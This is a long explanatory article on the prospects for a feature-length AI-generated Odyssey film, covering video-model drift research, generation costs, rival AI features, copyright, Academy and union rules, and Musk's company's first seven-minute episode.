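Faure edited last and considered editing the most important stage: "Generation produces material. Editing makes a film." While editing, he also added many effects by hand, such as ink splatters and the pulse on the heart monitor. Bugaj lined up pictures and dialogue in Genvid's own editor, then exported the project to other programs for the final cut and sound. People also edited, mixed and colour graded *On This Day… 1776*, according to TVBEurope's *Darren Aronofsky employs Google DeepMind to recreate the AI-merican Revolution*. Colour grading, in which a technician matches the tones of neighbouring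 shots, is especially useful with AI clips because two clips of the same beach rarely have the same light.

Finally, an upscaling model enlarges the picture. A 4K frame has nine times as many pixels as one at 720p, the highest resolution at which Grok Imagine accepts reference images. The upscaler has to generate the extra pixels, and it can add pores, threads or brushstrokes that do not belong. On *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, the artists criticised the enlarged shots and the researchers adjusted the model until the added detail suited the paintings.

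### Why a single long generation does not replace the clips

The number of comparisons a typical generator makes grows with the square of the clip's length. A 100-minute film is 400 times as long as a 15-second clip. Generating it in one piece would take about 160,000 (400²) times as many comparisons as one clip, while generating 400 separate clips takes only 400 times as many. The computer must also hold the material in memory. *UnityShots* (2026) says this is why models that generate all shots together cannot reach the length of a long story, and *Memento* (2026) makes the same objection.

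Engineers can avoid the problem by using an autoregressive video model, which generates a short chunk of frames, then generates the next chunk based on the earlier frames, and so on for as long as the user likes. Users of an ordinary generator do something similar when they extend a clip from its last frame.

The weakness of this method is drift. During training, the earlier frames that guide the model usually come from clean video. When the model makes something new, they come from its own output, which has small flaws. The model continues from the flaws as if they belonged to the scene, and adds some more. Suppose that each chunk adds an error of size ε and inherits all the earlier ones. Chunk number k then has an error of kε, and the total over K chunks is:

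ε + 2ε + … + Kε = ε·K(K + 1)/2

Ten times as many chunks therefore bring almost a hundred times as much accumulated error. Real errors do not add up so neatly, but colours visibly become too strong and textures disappear. *ABot-World-0* (2026) also lists faces that change, movement that slows and pictures that freeze. In one test, a model was supposed to show a drink being poured, but the glass disappeared within 20 seconds.

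Even if a model could generate a hundred minutes without drift, filmmakers would still need to work in separate clips, so that a director who dislikes one shot can replace it without changing the others.

Cuts cause another difficulty. If Odysseus is off screen for twenty minutes, the last frame before his return doesn't show his face. *UnityShots* explains that a model relying on much earlier shots can drift as people and settings change, but one using only the latest clip fails to keep the characters consistent. Film-makers handle this by giving the generator both kinds of guidance. invideo recommends supplying the final seconds of the previous clip together with the character and location sheets, because its ordinary "extend" function doesn't accept reference images.

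### Training a model on its own output

If drift comes from training on clean examples, one remedy is to train the model on the kind of flawed material it will work from in use. Self Forcing (2025) does this by having the model generate a sequence during training and a stronger model judge the result. *LongForcing* (2026) points out that this correction covers only a short stretch of video, and drift can return beyond it.

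Wang, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Forcing*, found a cheaper way. The researchers took a noisy chunk, x_t, and had the same model make two estimates of v (the difference between the noise and the video), once after clean frames and once after frames that had drifted:

Δ = v(x_t, clean frames) − v(x_t, drifted frames)

Everything else was the same, so Δ measures the error caused by the bad frames. Repeating the comparison with different random noise left about 95% of Δ unchanged. Most of the error was therefore predictable, and a small network could learn to cancel it.

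The researchers left the original model unchanged and added a corrector with 5.9 million adjustable numbers, 0.4% of the model's size. They first trained it to supply Δ for videos that had already drifted. Then they generated new videos with it switched on and trained it on those too, penalising any correction that made the following chunk worse. Five-second clips that the same model had made all at once, rather than chunk by chunk, could serve as the clean examples because they don't drift. All of this took about a day on one graphics processor.

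To test the corrector, they generated 50-second videos from 128 prompts and measured how far an automatic picture-quality score for the whole video fell below the score for its first fifth. The drop was 11.3 points without the corrector and 1.65 with it. Adding 40 real clips to the training material eliminated the drop (−0.16). Three simpler remedies that required no training made drift worse. In a study with 33 viewers, who saw the last ten seconds of each video, 93% of judgments favoured the corrected version over the original and 84% favoured it over Self Forcing. Viewers had no clear preference between the corrected version and SkyReels-V2, a model retrained at much greater expense.

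*Trajectory Forcing* (November 2026) also trains a model on its own sequences, using a second model to reward each sequence as a whole. Its model scored 0.84 points higher than Self Forcing on a general benchmark. On 30-second videos, it had the best total score among methods without special training on long videos.

These are advances, but Wang and colleagues worked at 480p, and 50 seconds is 1/120 of a 100-minute film. Few films need an unbroken 100-minute shot, however. The practical benefit for an *Odyssey* would be steadier long takes, such as a speech in the hall at Ithaca, and fewer cuts made only to hide declining image quality.

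### Memory of earlier shots

Other researchers generate a film as separate shots and try to give the generator the right reference pictures for each one. *UnityShots* keeps two memories, one of the opening shot and one of the end of the latest shot, and covers speakers' identities as well as their looks. *CineMem* (2026) groups stored details from all earlier frames and retrieves only a fixed amount for each new frame, which limits the computation. *GroundShot* (2026) generates shots out of story order and rearranges them later. If a character first appears as a small, blurred figure, that picture makes a poor reference for later shots, so the system generates a clearer shot of the character first.

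*REEL* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough test. It pairs an existing video generator with a planner, a language model that can interpret images. For each shot, the planner searches a memory bank for useful images and requests any that are missing. It then sends the generator a more detailed prompt and a ranked list of reference images, each labelled with a purpose such as "keep this face". After checking the resulting clip, the planner can request another attempt, and it selects what to save for later.

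The hardest part is knowing what to keep the same between shots. When Athena disguises Odysseus as a beggar, his skin, hair and clothes have to change, but the scar above his knee has to stay because his old nurse recognises him by it. A system that always retrieves the most similar earlier picture could show him without his disguise too soon. Xu and colleagues therefore trained the planner on runs of consecutive shots, in which a badly chosen memory lowered the reward for later shots.

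On a benchmark of 30 stories and 300 shots, the planner raised a measure of consistency between shots from 0.457 to 0.526 (15.1%) with one generator and from 0.440 to 0.531 (20.7%) with another, compared with a version that kept no memory of what it had generated. On the researchers' own benchmark, removing the search through earlier shots lowered the score for whole stories from 45.6 to 35.3 out of 100, while removing either the newly made references or the inspection lowered it by about three points. The planner also worked with the commercial generators Seedance 2.5 and Kling 3.0 without further training.

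On the researchers' own benchmark, a simple search for matching pictures did better on consistency alone, with 55.0 points against 49.2 for one generator. The planner was better at following the story, including intended changes. An AI model scored the results. The stories averaged nine shots, whereas a character in a feature may have to look the same in hundreds.

### Planning by agents

AI agents can also do some of the director's and editor's work. *Better Call CineCrew* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the jobs of a film crew. One chooses the period, style and cast, and another makes character sheets and pictures of the sets. Others turn the script into a plan that specifies what happens in each clip, how to film it, and the exact instructions for the generator. The system makes a still image first, then animates it. A reviewing agent checks the result for faults such as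 changed faces or vanished props, edits the part of the plan that caused them, and tries again.

The researchers tested the system on 20 stories. It scored 75.1 for keeping identities consistent, compared with 67.2 for the commercial product LTX-Studio, and 78.6 for props, compared with 73.2. LTX-Studio was better at obeying physics. Removing the stored character and set pictures lowered the system's identity score to 61.3, below LTX-Studio's. Removing the reviewer hardly affected faces but lowered the score for props to 70.2. Both findings agree with what human makers report, which is that good reference images do the most to keep a face consistent and that checking catches objects that disappear from a scene.

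Twenty-four people also rated the results on a five-point scale. They gave the system 4.25 for overall preference and LTX-Studio 3.17, but thought LTX-Studio staged its scenes better. Each sample had at least five consecutive clips, which is enough to notice if a face changes but not to judge the pacing of a film.

Related systems cover more of the process. *FilmWorld* (2026) adapts novels and keeps one record of every character's identity, condition and location for the whole film. *WeVisCut* (2026) starts from a fixed narration and makes the editing decisions. The Director Agent in *Long-Horizon Audio-Visual Generation for Persistent Stories and Interactive Worlds* (2026) plans, generates, checks and assembles a film without needing a person to approve each shot. Researchers are therefore already building software that fits the strictest reading of Musk's promise, in which a user types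 a request and software makes the film. None of these tests shows that an agent can keep a story coherent for an hour and a half.

### What 100 minutes would cost

The number of takes affects the price. In a rough example, a 100-minute film has shots that average four seconds, close to the pace of Thompson's trailer, and the makers generate ten six-second takes for each shot.

- 100 minutes × 60 = 6,000 seconds of film
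- 6,000 ÷ 4 = 1,500 shots
- 1,500 × 10 × 6 = 90,000 seconds of generated video

The makers would use one of every 15 seconds of video they generate. At xAI's price of $0.14 a second for 720p, the video would cost $12,600. A starting image adds one cent per request, or $150 for all 15,000 takes. The table shows how these figures change if the number of takes is closer to that of invideo's animated episode or of *Hell Grind*.

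| Takes per shot | Generated video | Cost at 480p | Cost at 720p | Cost at 1080p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36,000 seconds | $2,880 | $5,040 | $9,000 |
| 10 | 90,000 seconds | $7,200 | $12,600 | $22,500 |
| 64 | 576,000 seconds | $46,080 | $80,640 | $144,000 |

Longer clips raise the total further. *Hell Grind*'s makers generated about 15 seconds at a time, and 64 takes of that length for each of 1,500 shots would cost $360,000 at 1080p. That is close to the $400,000 that Higgsfield, the company behind the 95-minute film, says it spent on computing. Some reported costs are much lower. Genvid reports a cost of $2,000 for *The Seeker*, which runs more than 20 minutes. At that rate, 100 minutes would cost at most about $10,000. Fstoppers reports a budget in the middle five figures for *Odysseus: The Fall*, a 135-minute AI film that one person largely made in three months.

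The sum leaves out generating the stills, separate voices and music, upscaling, editing software, legal advice, scenes that the director later cuts and, above all, wages. Watching 90,000 seconds of video once takes only 25 hours. But if a person spends half an hour on each shot preparing stills, writing prompts, and choosing and repairing clips, 1,500 shots take 750 hours. At $50 an hour, that is $37,500, about three times the cost of the video at 720p. Both the half-hour and the wage are guesses, and an elaborate battle could take far longer. All these amounts are trivial for a company of SpaceXAI's size, so money was not the obstacle to a full-length film by the end of the year.

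### How many mistakes would remain

Suppose that after all the selection and repair, 1% of the finished shots still contain a continuity error that an attentive viewer would notice, such as a changed face or a ship with a different sail. This rate is an assumption, since the research scores above do not count visible errors. In 1,500 shots, the expected number is:

1,500 × 0.01 = 15

That is one error about every seven minutes. If errors occur independently, the chance that the film has none is:

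0.99^1,500 ≈ 0.00000028

The chance of a film without errors is less than one in a million. For an even chance, the makers would have to reduce the error rate to about one shot in 2,200. If reviewers checked the whole film again and fixed nine in ten errors, an average of 1.5 would remain, and the chance of a perfect film would be about 22%.

Ordinary feature films contain continuity errors, such as an actor picking up the wrong cup, and most viewers miss them or don't care. The errors in an AI-made film can be more disturbing, because a character's features, such as the shape of the nose, can change from one shot to the next.

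The assumption that errors occur independently is also doubtful. If the reference image of Penelope is poor, she may look wrong in a hundred shots while the rest of the film is fine. For the same average error rate, this clustering makes an error-free film more likely than the formula suggests. It also makes the worst case worse, and a director who finds the fault late has to generate all of her scenes again.

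## Other AI-made features and the rules they meet

The London AI film company Fountain 0 had nearly finished a feature-length AI film of the same story when Musk made the July promise. It announced *Odysseus: The Fall* on 14 July 2026, three days before Nolan's film opened in American cinemas. The announced running time was 135 minutes, more than three times the Academy's minimum for a feature.

### *Odysseus: The Fall*

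Ash Koosha, a co-founder of the company, wrote and directed the film, composed its score and used his own face for Odysseus, according to gen-ai.news' *The 2.5-hour AI-generated Odyssey movie is 2.5 hours too long* (2026). He worked on it part-time for three months, and humans voiced the characters, The A.V. Club reported. His brother Pooya collaborated with him, and Tom Rogers, the company's chairman, was executive producer. Eleven other people let Koosha use their likenesses.

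The pictures came from Kling, a Chinese video generator. Generative AI Art's *Odysseus*, a newsletter article, adds that Koosha used Google's image generator Nano Banana and edited the script with Claude, Anthropic's language model. If so, he probably made stills and then animated them, as Thompson did for his *Odyssey* trailer.

Fountain 0 put the budget in the middle five figures. John Walker (2026), in *Someone's Made A 135 Minutes AI Slop Version Of The Odyssey*, took this to mean about $50,000, or one five-thousandth of what Nolan spent. But the two budgets cover different things. ThePrint's *The Odyssey gets an AI adaptation* (2026) reported that the money went only on credits for the AI software, so the figure excludes Koosha's three months of work. At Grok Imagine's price for 720p video, $50,000 would buy about 99 hours, or 44 times the length of the film, so Koosha could afford to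 discard most of what he generated.

Some reporters in July expected the film that weekend, but its makers held it back. GamesRadar+'s *The Odyssey AI filmmakers promise they're not "going against" Christopher Nolan* reported on 22 July, the day of Musk's promise, that Pooya Koosha wanted to wait until at least late summer so that people would not feel "overloaded and confused". Rogers said the company could have released it already. It was out by 16 September, when gen-ai.news summarised a review from The Verge. The summary gives a length of two and a half hours, 15 minutes longer than announced. Koosha was still working on the film in July and may have lengthened it, or the reviewer may have rounded up.

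The early mockery was a response to a teaser. Fstoppers quoted "rancid slop" and "AI parasite" as two of the milder comments. Kotaku's Walker found the trailer impressive for something made with AI, but noticed that Odysseus's face changes from moment to moment, people look wrong when they run, and some rock-throwing figures change shape and colour between cuts. If Koosha used reference images, they did not keep the characters consistent.

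Judging from the summary and title of its review, The Verge's reviewer saw the whole film and disliked it. gen-ai.news writes that "critics" found it a difficult watch but cites only this one review. In GamesRadar+'s *An AI-generated version of The Odyssey is set to release*, Fountain 0's Rogers says he doesn't think "anybody is going to think this film is better than Nolan's film", and hopes that people will watch both and compare.

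Koosha's film is the best evidence that two of Musk's conditions, the length and the deadline, could be met. One person working part-time made a Homeric film more than two hours long in about 90 days. Musk had a far richer company and five months, even if work began only after the 31 July update. Kling and Grok Imagine are different products, but both make only short clips.

Koosha's film is much weaker evidence about the other conditions. The synopsis describes the *Odyssey* as seen "from inside the water, in the last minutes of the man who caused it", which suggests that Odysseus drowns. He drowns in Dante's *Inferno*, but in Book 11 of Homer's poem the ghost of the prophet Tiresias tells him he will die gently in old age. Koosha was free to change the ending because he had promised only "my own version of the story", whereas Musk had promised to be true to Homer.

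### *Dreams of Violets* and *Hell Grind*

Koosha's only previous feature, *Dreams of Violets*, is about the killing of thousands of Iranians during the uprising of January 2026. He and Pooya, both first-time film-makers, finished it in two months for less than $2,000, according to Fountain 0's *“Dreams of Violets” to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival*. The company called it the first fully AI-generated "live-action" feature that a major festival had accepted. "Live-action" here means only that the pictures look like photography, since nobody filmed any action.

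The Kooshas built this film from vignettes that move between different people. Walker suspected that they chose this form to avoid having to keep one face consistent for 74 minutes. The form also suited their budget. At Grok Imagine's 720p price, $2,000 buys just under four hours of video, about three times the film's length, so they could not have made many attempts at each shot unless their own tools were cheaper. An *Odyssey* film would have to keep one face consistent, because Odysseus is on screen for most of the story.

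The AI company Higgsfield produced *Hell Grind*, about four street thieves who travel to hell. Fifteen people made the 95-minute film in 14 days for about $500,000, according to Fortress of Solitude. If the whole film needed as many clips per minute as its opening part, the total was about 61,500, and each person had to generate and judge roughly 290 a day. That is possible if people work quickly, but it leaves little time to reconsider a scene. Higgsfield estimated that the film would have cost around $50 million without AI, though the company has an interest in a high figure. It also wrongly described *Hell Grind* as the first AI feature, since the animated *Where the Robots Grow* was released in 2024.

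| | *Odysseus: The Fall* | *Dreams of Violets* | *Hell Grind* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 135 minutes as announced | 74 or 75 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Reported cost | About $50,000 | Under $2,000 | About $500,000 |
| Cost per finished minute | About $370 | Under $30 | About $5,300 |
| Makers | Mainly one person | Two brothers | 15 people |
| Time | Three months, part-time | Two months | 14 days |
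| First shown | Online rental, by mid-September 2026 | Tribeca Festival, June 2026 | Cannes, May 2026, outside the festival |
| Reception | Hostile comments on the teaser; a very bad review in The Verge | Poor reviews; The A.V. Club compared it to a snuff film | Viewers and Fortress of Solitude disliked the trailer |

A film can screen in Cannes without being selected by the festival, because companies can hire a cinema in the town during the festival's film market, as JoBlo's *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes* (2026) explained. The festival stated that *Hell Grind* was not part of its programme, according to PetaPixel's *A Feature-Length AI-Generated ‘Live Action’ Movie Is Premiering at Tribeca* (2026). Tribeca's programmers did select *Dreams of Violets*, so it passed a festival's selection process, which the other two did not.

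People use the term "AI film" loosely. In September 2025 OpenAI backed *Critterz*, an animated feature about woodland creatures with a budget of up to $30 million and a nine-month schedule. Its producers hoped to show it at Cannes the following May, according to AFP's *OpenAI backs AI-animated film for Cannes debut* (2025). They planned to use human voice actors and artists' drawings, which partly explains why the budget was larger than Koosha's.

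All three films in the table consist entirely of generated pictures, but far more films contain some AI work. Netflix said that more than 300 of its films this year used generative AI in post-production, according to The Spectator Australia (2026). In such films, a camera recorded the actors, and software may have extended a background or removed a wire. This difference matters because most of the rules below depend on how much of a film a person made.

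### Copyright in a film of a very old poem

Anyone may film the *Odyssey*, because Homer's Greek is in the public domain, as are old English translations such as Samuel Butler's of 1900. Recent translations, including Emily Wilson's and Daniel Mendelsohn's, are still under copyright, so a film-maker needs permission to use their wording in dialogue. A film-maker may use the same episodes as Nolan but may not copy his dialogue or the particular look of his Cyclops. An AI generator makes accidental copying a risk, because it can produce something close to a famous image without the user asking for it. Universal, Nolan's studio, and Disney sued the image company Midjourney in June 2025 over pictures of their characters.

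The makers of an AI *Odyssey* would find it harder to stop others from copying their film, because American copyright requires a human author. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register a picture with his software named as its only author, and a federal appeals court ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. The appeals court did not have to decide how much a person must contribute, because Thaler had disclaimed any contribution. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

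The US Copyright Office addressed that question in a January 2025 report, which concluded that prompts alone do not make the user the author of the result, at least with the technology then available. A prompt conveys an idea, but the generator determines most of how the idea looks, so the same prompt can produce different results. Trying many times and keeping the best result does not make the user the author either. On this reasoning, the makers of *Hell Grind* could own the text of a 3,000-word prompt but not the clip it produced, even after 64 attempts.

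One objection is that photographers also choose among many pictures and do not control every detail. The Office answers that a photographer decides on the framing, light and moment of a particular image, while a user of a generator asks for these without knowing what it will produce. That answer becomes less convincing as users gain control, for example by fixing the first and last frames of a clip. Jason Allen, who wrote at least 624 prompts for a picture that won an art prize in 2022, has challenged the Office's position in court.

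A person can still own a good deal of a generated film. The closest precedent is a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, whose pictures came from Midjourney. In 2023 the Office limited the author's registration to the text she had written and to her selection and arrangement of words and pictures. An edited film is also an arrangement of chosen pictures, so the same approach would give roughly this result:

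| Part of an AI-made *Odyssey* | Likely position in US law |
|---|---|
| Homer's plot, characters and Greek text | Free for anyone to use |
| A script that a person wrote | The writer owns what is new in it, but not what comes from Homer |
| A clip generated from a written prompt | No copyright |
| A clip generated from a person's own drawing | Copyright in whatever remains visible of the drawing |
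| Music by a human composer, recordings of human voices | Copyright |
| A voice or score that software generated from prompts | No copyright |
| The choice and order of shots | Copyright in the arrangement, not in each shot |

A rival could therefore copy one generated shot of a ship into another film, but could not upload and sell the whole of *Odysseus: The Fall*. Koosha has a stronger claim because he used human voices and wrote his own music instead of keeping the sound that came with each clip. Anyone who registers such a film must tell the Copyright Office which substantial parts are AI-generated.

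British law may give Fountain 0 more protection. Since 1988 it has protected computer-generated works with no human author for 50 years, and it treats whoever made the arrangements necessary to create the work as the author. The government has consulted on abolishing this rule, which the courts have hardly tested. Ownership matters less to Musk's company than to a studio that depends on sales and licences, because Musk's company can use an *Odyssey* to advertise its generator even if other people copy the shots.

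### What the Academy requires

In April 2025 the Academy announced that generative AI tools "neither help nor harm the chances of achieving a nomination". It told voters to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative work. A few weeks earlier Adrien Brody had won best actor for *The Brutalist*, whose makers had used AI to correct the stars' Hungarian pronunciation. A ban on all AI would have excluded that film and many others that contain a few shots altered with AI.

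The Academy's rules for the 2027 ceremony, published in May 2026, are stricter about actors and writers. A role can qualify for an acting award only if it was "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent", and a screenplay needs a human author. Koosha consented to the use of his own face, but Kling generated the movements and expressions, so his Odysseus would probably not qualify. It is less clear whether a script would qualify if a person wrote it and a language model edited it. The Academy can ask for more information about how the makers used AI.

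A wholly generated feature can still compete for other awards, including best picture, but it must first play for at least seven consecutive days in a commercial cinema in one of six American metropolitan areas. A candidate for best picture also needs a wider release and the inclusion form described earlier. A company of SpaceXAI's size could easily hire the screens. The obstacle is the order of release, because a film first shown to the public online is ineligible. Fountain 0 therefore gave up any chance of an Oscar when it put *Odysseus: The Fall* on its website. The rules make an exception for a short excerpt, of about ten minutes or a tenth of the film. The seven-minute Episode 1 would qualify if it were part of a 90-minute feature and the rest opened in cinemas, but not if the *Odyssey* continued online as a series.

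Musk didn't mention awards, so these rules don't affect whether he keeps his promise. They are relevant to his complaint that the Academy cares about the wrong things, because the rule most likely to exclude his film from an acting award doesn't concern diversity.

### Union terms for invented actors

SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, does not forbid AI performers. The basic terms date from the contract that ended its 2023 strike. That contract expired in June 2026 and the union negotiated a new one, so producers have to check the new contract for details such as payments. The 2023 terms distinguish between a digital replica, which imitates a real performer, and a synthetic performer, which looks like a real actor but is not recognisable as anyone in particular and is not voiced by a person.

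To use a replica, the producer must get the performer's consent, give a reasonably specific description of the intended use, and usually pay. To use a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise have played, the producer must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. The union's objections go beyond the terms of its contract. In September 2025, it said that Tilly Norwood, a generated "actress" whose creator was looking for an agent, "is not an actor".

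Koosha's characters would count mainly as replicas because he based them on real people. He had their permission, which avoids the worst abuse, but GamesRadar+ says they opted in to the use of their likenesses in "AI projects", which might be too vague under a union contract. If the makers of a Grok *Odyssey* invented all the faces and let the software generate the voices, the whole cast would be synthetic performers.

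These terms bind only companies that have signed the contract. An AI company that has not signed may generate any number of actors, as long as it does not copy a recognisable person, which many American states prohibit under separate laws. The union's main power over such a company is to bar its members from working for it. That would hurt a producer who wanted to cast Damon, but not one who planned to use no human actors.

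The Writers Guild of America's terms, also from 2023, cover credit and pay. Under them, an AI model cannot count as a writer, and a studio cannot pay a writer the lower rewrite rate for working from an AI-made draft. Writers may use AI if the company agrees, but the company may not force them to. The guild negotiated a new contract in 2026 too.

Actors fear that companies will train AI on their performances without their knowledge, and that only the famous will be able to afford legal protection, according to a feature from Goldsmiths, a London university. Contracts cover this concern less well. The consent twelve people gave for *Odysseus: The Fall* does not resolve it. Kling could animate their faces only because its makers had trained it on a great many videos of other people moving.

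### Nolan's "Trojan horse" and the case for cheap films

Nolan is involved in this dispute both personally and as president of the Directors Guild of America. The guild's latest contract contains some protections against generative AI, according to Сизов (2026) in *Режисер фільму «Одіссея» Крістофер Нолан називає штучний інтелект очевидним «троянським конем»*, an article from a Ukrainian technology site. In an interview with the French journalist Hugo Travers on 14 July, the day Fountain 0 announced its film, Nolan called AI "a Trojan horse that everyone knows the Greeks are inside". He added that the horse was made of glass, according to Dawn.

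By this Nolan meant that people can see the danger, though he did not tell Travers exactly what it is. He called public suspicion healthy and said that people should question both new technology and the motives of those who offer it. He did not reject every use of the technology, since he thought scepticism was how people would get the best from it.

Christopher Nolan said in an interview that AI had arrived in film-making at "exactly the wrong time" (Lindsay, 2026, *Christopher Nolan Says AI Is Hitting at 'Exactly the Wrong Time'*). He had never seen "a more rapid wholesale dismissal" of a supposedly fundamental advance, according to Gamereactor's *Christopher Nolan says younger generations are "utterly rejecting" AI slop*. In Paris, he said that big productions shot on location would survive, according to Oman Observer's *People 'disdain' AI, says director Christopher Nolan*.

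His evidence was the success of *Backrooms* and *Obsession*, two horror films by young directors who relied on practical effects, according to tbreak (2026). Their success shows that young people will pay for slow, strange films that a crew built and photographed, but not that they would refuse an AI film, because nobody offered them a comparable one. Kane Parsons, the director of *Backrooms*, became famous as a teenager for online videos he made largely with 3D software, so his fans do not seem to mind computer-generated images.

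The reactions to *Hell Grind* and *Odysseus: The Fall* give Nolan's view more support, although people who comment on a trailer may not represent the public. But the popularity of Grok's video generator and of Musk's *Iliad* trailer suggests that many people enjoy AI video when it is short and free. Viewers of those 300 Netflix films also accepted some AI work, mostly without knowing it, but a maker of AI features needs viewers who accept it knowingly.

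Koosha, who works without a studio, answers Nolan in a statement quoted by Fstoppers, arguing that AI threatens only "the distance between a person with a story and the means to tell it". He adds that every film worth watching was made by a person with something urgent to say, not by a tool. *Dreams of Violets* illustrates his argument better than his *Odyssey* does, because no crew could have gone to Iran to restage the killings there, and two beginners with $2,000 could not have built the streets elsewhere. But The A.V. Club made a serious complaint, calling the result "essentially an AI-generated snuff film". Viewers know that the actors in a drama are pretending and that a camera was there for a documentary. Realistic pictures of a recent massacre made without actors or a camera can seem to exploit the dead, even when the film-makers sympathise with them.

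Walker doubts that Koosha's motives are mainly artistic, because Fountain 0 hopes to sell its software to others. He cites the programmer Dylan Beattie, who asked why someone with a machine that builds houses in six hours would look for investors instead of building houses and selling them. The suspicion is reasonable, and it applies equally to Higgsfield and Musk, who also profit if people believe that their generators can make films. It doesn't prove that the tools are bad, since Kodak sold film for more than a century and left most of the film-making to its customers.

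Isaacs, a film-maker interviewed by Goldsmiths, expected interesting directors to use AI "in a reflexive way" and others to make cheap versions of *The Lord of the Rings* or the *Odyssey*. The cheap versions may not need much public approval, so they could make money even if Nolan is right about almost everyone. At $9.99 a rental, about 5,000 customers would cover a $50,000 budget, before any fees and without paying Koosha for his time.

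## The first episode and the state of the promise in December 2026

On Friday 23 October 2026, Musk's company posted seven minutes of video on X from its Grok Imagine account, with the words "Watch Episode 1 of our Odyssey series made with Grok Imagine." The episode was free, unlike Fountain 0's *Odyssey*. The post credits Wonder Studios and the director Dev Walker with a "creative collaboration", and GeekTyrant's *Elon Musk Challenges Christopher Nolan With an AI-Generated THE ODYSSEY* (2026) reproduces it in full. *Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée* (Loupia, 2026) reported that Musk then shared the episode on X himself.

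Musk had promised a "full-length movie" in July. The October post called the project a series, without explaining the change or giving a number of episodes. According to GeekTyrant, there was no confirmed schedule for more episodes. A series could still be as long as a film. At seven minutes for each of Homer's 24 books, it would run 168 minutes, close to the length of Nolan's film. But a company can stop a series after any episode without leaving an obvious fragment, as it would if it released only seven minutes of a film.

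The post does not mention David Thompson, whom Musk had invited in June to make a full movie and whose Calypso clip accompanied the July promise. After the promise, X offered three cash prizes of up to $100,000 for prompts that showed what Grok Imagine could do with video and voices, according to GamesRadar+'s *Christopher Nolan can rest easy*. The contest suggests that the company was looking outside its own staff for people who could get good results from the generator, though nothing links it to the episode.

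### Wonder Studios and Dev Walker

Justin Hackney and the entrepreneur Xavier Collins founded Wonder Studios in London in April 2025. Hackney is a film-maker and a former creative director of ElevenLabs, which makes speech software, according to NeuronFeed's startup directory entry *wonder studios*. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the founders want Wonder to become the A24 of AI production. A24, the American company behind *Moonlight* and *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, is known for unusual films on modest budgets.

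Wonder, the studio that worked on Musk's *Odyssey*, first raised $3 million, partly from individual investors. They included Laura Modiano, OpenAI's head of startups, and Ammaar Reshi, a design lead at Google DeepMind, according to Screen Daily. Both companies are among Musk's main competitors in AI. Wonder raised another $12 million in October 2025, in a round led by the venture capital firm Atomico.

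The studio's best-known original work was *Beyond the Loop*, an anthology of four ten-minute films from the summer of 2025, each by a different maker. The first, *Memory Maker*, follows an artist who creates lifelike memories for androids. World Screen's *Wonder Studios Begins AI-Driven Anthology Rollout* names the four makers or teams, and Dev Walker is not among them. It also lists Kling, which also generated the video for *Odysseus: The Fall*, as the video generator and ElevenLabs as the source of the voices. According to Startups Magazine, Wonder had also made a music video for the Scottish singer Lewis Capaldi with Google DeepMind and was planning a documentary with Campfire Studios, an established producer. The studio had made films about as long as Episode 1, but none of these projects was a finished feature.

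Dev Walker, who posts on X as glumlot_, has a much lower profile. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes Walker as a film-maker who specialises in AI, and no earlier film of Walker's seems to have attracted press coverage. (John Walker, who reviewed the trailer for Koosha's *Odyssey*, is someone else.)

The Grok Imagine account offered to publish "a full breakdown of how it was done" if viewers asked for one in the comments. EconoTimes' *Grok Imagine Introduces Seven-Minute AI-Generated Version of 'The Odyssey'* (2026) also reported the offer, but no breakdown seems to have appeared by early December. Wonder has done something similar for its anthology, filming the makers at work partly "to show the level of craft required", according to Wonder Studios' *Beyond the Loop*. Neither Wonder nor SpaceXAI responded when Quiroz-Gutierrez asked for comment.

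As a result, the public does not know who wrote the script, when work began or how many clips the makers generated. They needed at least 28, because seven minutes is 420 seconds and a clip lasts at most 15. The real number must be far higher. Seven minutes would take about 385 clips at the rate of invideo's three-minute animated episode, and about 4,500 at the rate of *Hell Grind*. If every clip lasted 15 seconds, 385 clips would cost about $800 at xAI's public price for 720p, and 4,500 would cost about $9,500. Musk's company owns the generator, so it probably spent less than that, not counting whatever it paid the studio.

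A breakdown could also show where the voices came from. In June the company wrote that Thompson made his trailer "entirely with" Grok Imagine. The wording in the October post is only "made with", which may mean the same thing but would also be true if the makers had recorded the narrator or generated the music in another program.

### The seven minutes

A narrator with a British accent opens the episode with backstory that "seems to go on forever", according to the TechCrunch review that Ammon News reprinted. A series of bearded men then shout at each other. Odysseus, who does not want to join the coming war, argues about it and slams a table. His wife, Penelope, calls him "my love" but urges him to do his duty.

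The Greeks sail for Troy, and one of the soldiers gets seasick. Warriors prepare to fight and shout "vengeance!" The episode also shows a battle and the young Telemachus learning to fight while his father experiences the horrors of war. GeekTyrant compared the episode to a long video game trailer.

These events take place long before the *Odyssey* starts. Amprazis (2026), in *Πανωλεθρία για την «Οδύσσεια» του Elon Musk με AI*, objected that the episode concentrates on events from the *Iliad*. That is only partly right, because the *Iliad* covers a few weeks near the end of the war and leaves out the departure from Ithaca. A separate ancient Greek epic, the *Cypria*, told how the war began, but only fragments and a short summary survive.

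The *Odyssey* supports the idea that Odysseus was reluctant to go to war. In Book 24, the ghost of Agamemnon, who led the Greeks at Troy, meets the ghost of Amphimedon, one of the suitors Odysseus has just killed. Agamemnon recalls staying at Amphimedon's house on Ithaca when he and his brother Menelaus came to fetch Odysseus for the war. They had trouble persuading him, and the voyage took a whole month. Homer doesn't explain the reluctance or show them arguing with Odysseus, so the makers had to invent both the reason and the argument.

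The episode could have used a better-known story. In the *Cypria*, Odysseus pretended to be mad to avoid going to Troy, and Palamedes exposed him by threatening his infant son, Telemachus. Later writers added that Odysseus was ploughing with a horse and an ox yoked together, and that he proved his sanity by stopping when Palamedes laid the baby in front of the plough. The scene shows his cunning and his love for his son, and it hardly needs dialogue. Reviewers considered dialogue one of the episode's weak points, but none of them mentions this story.

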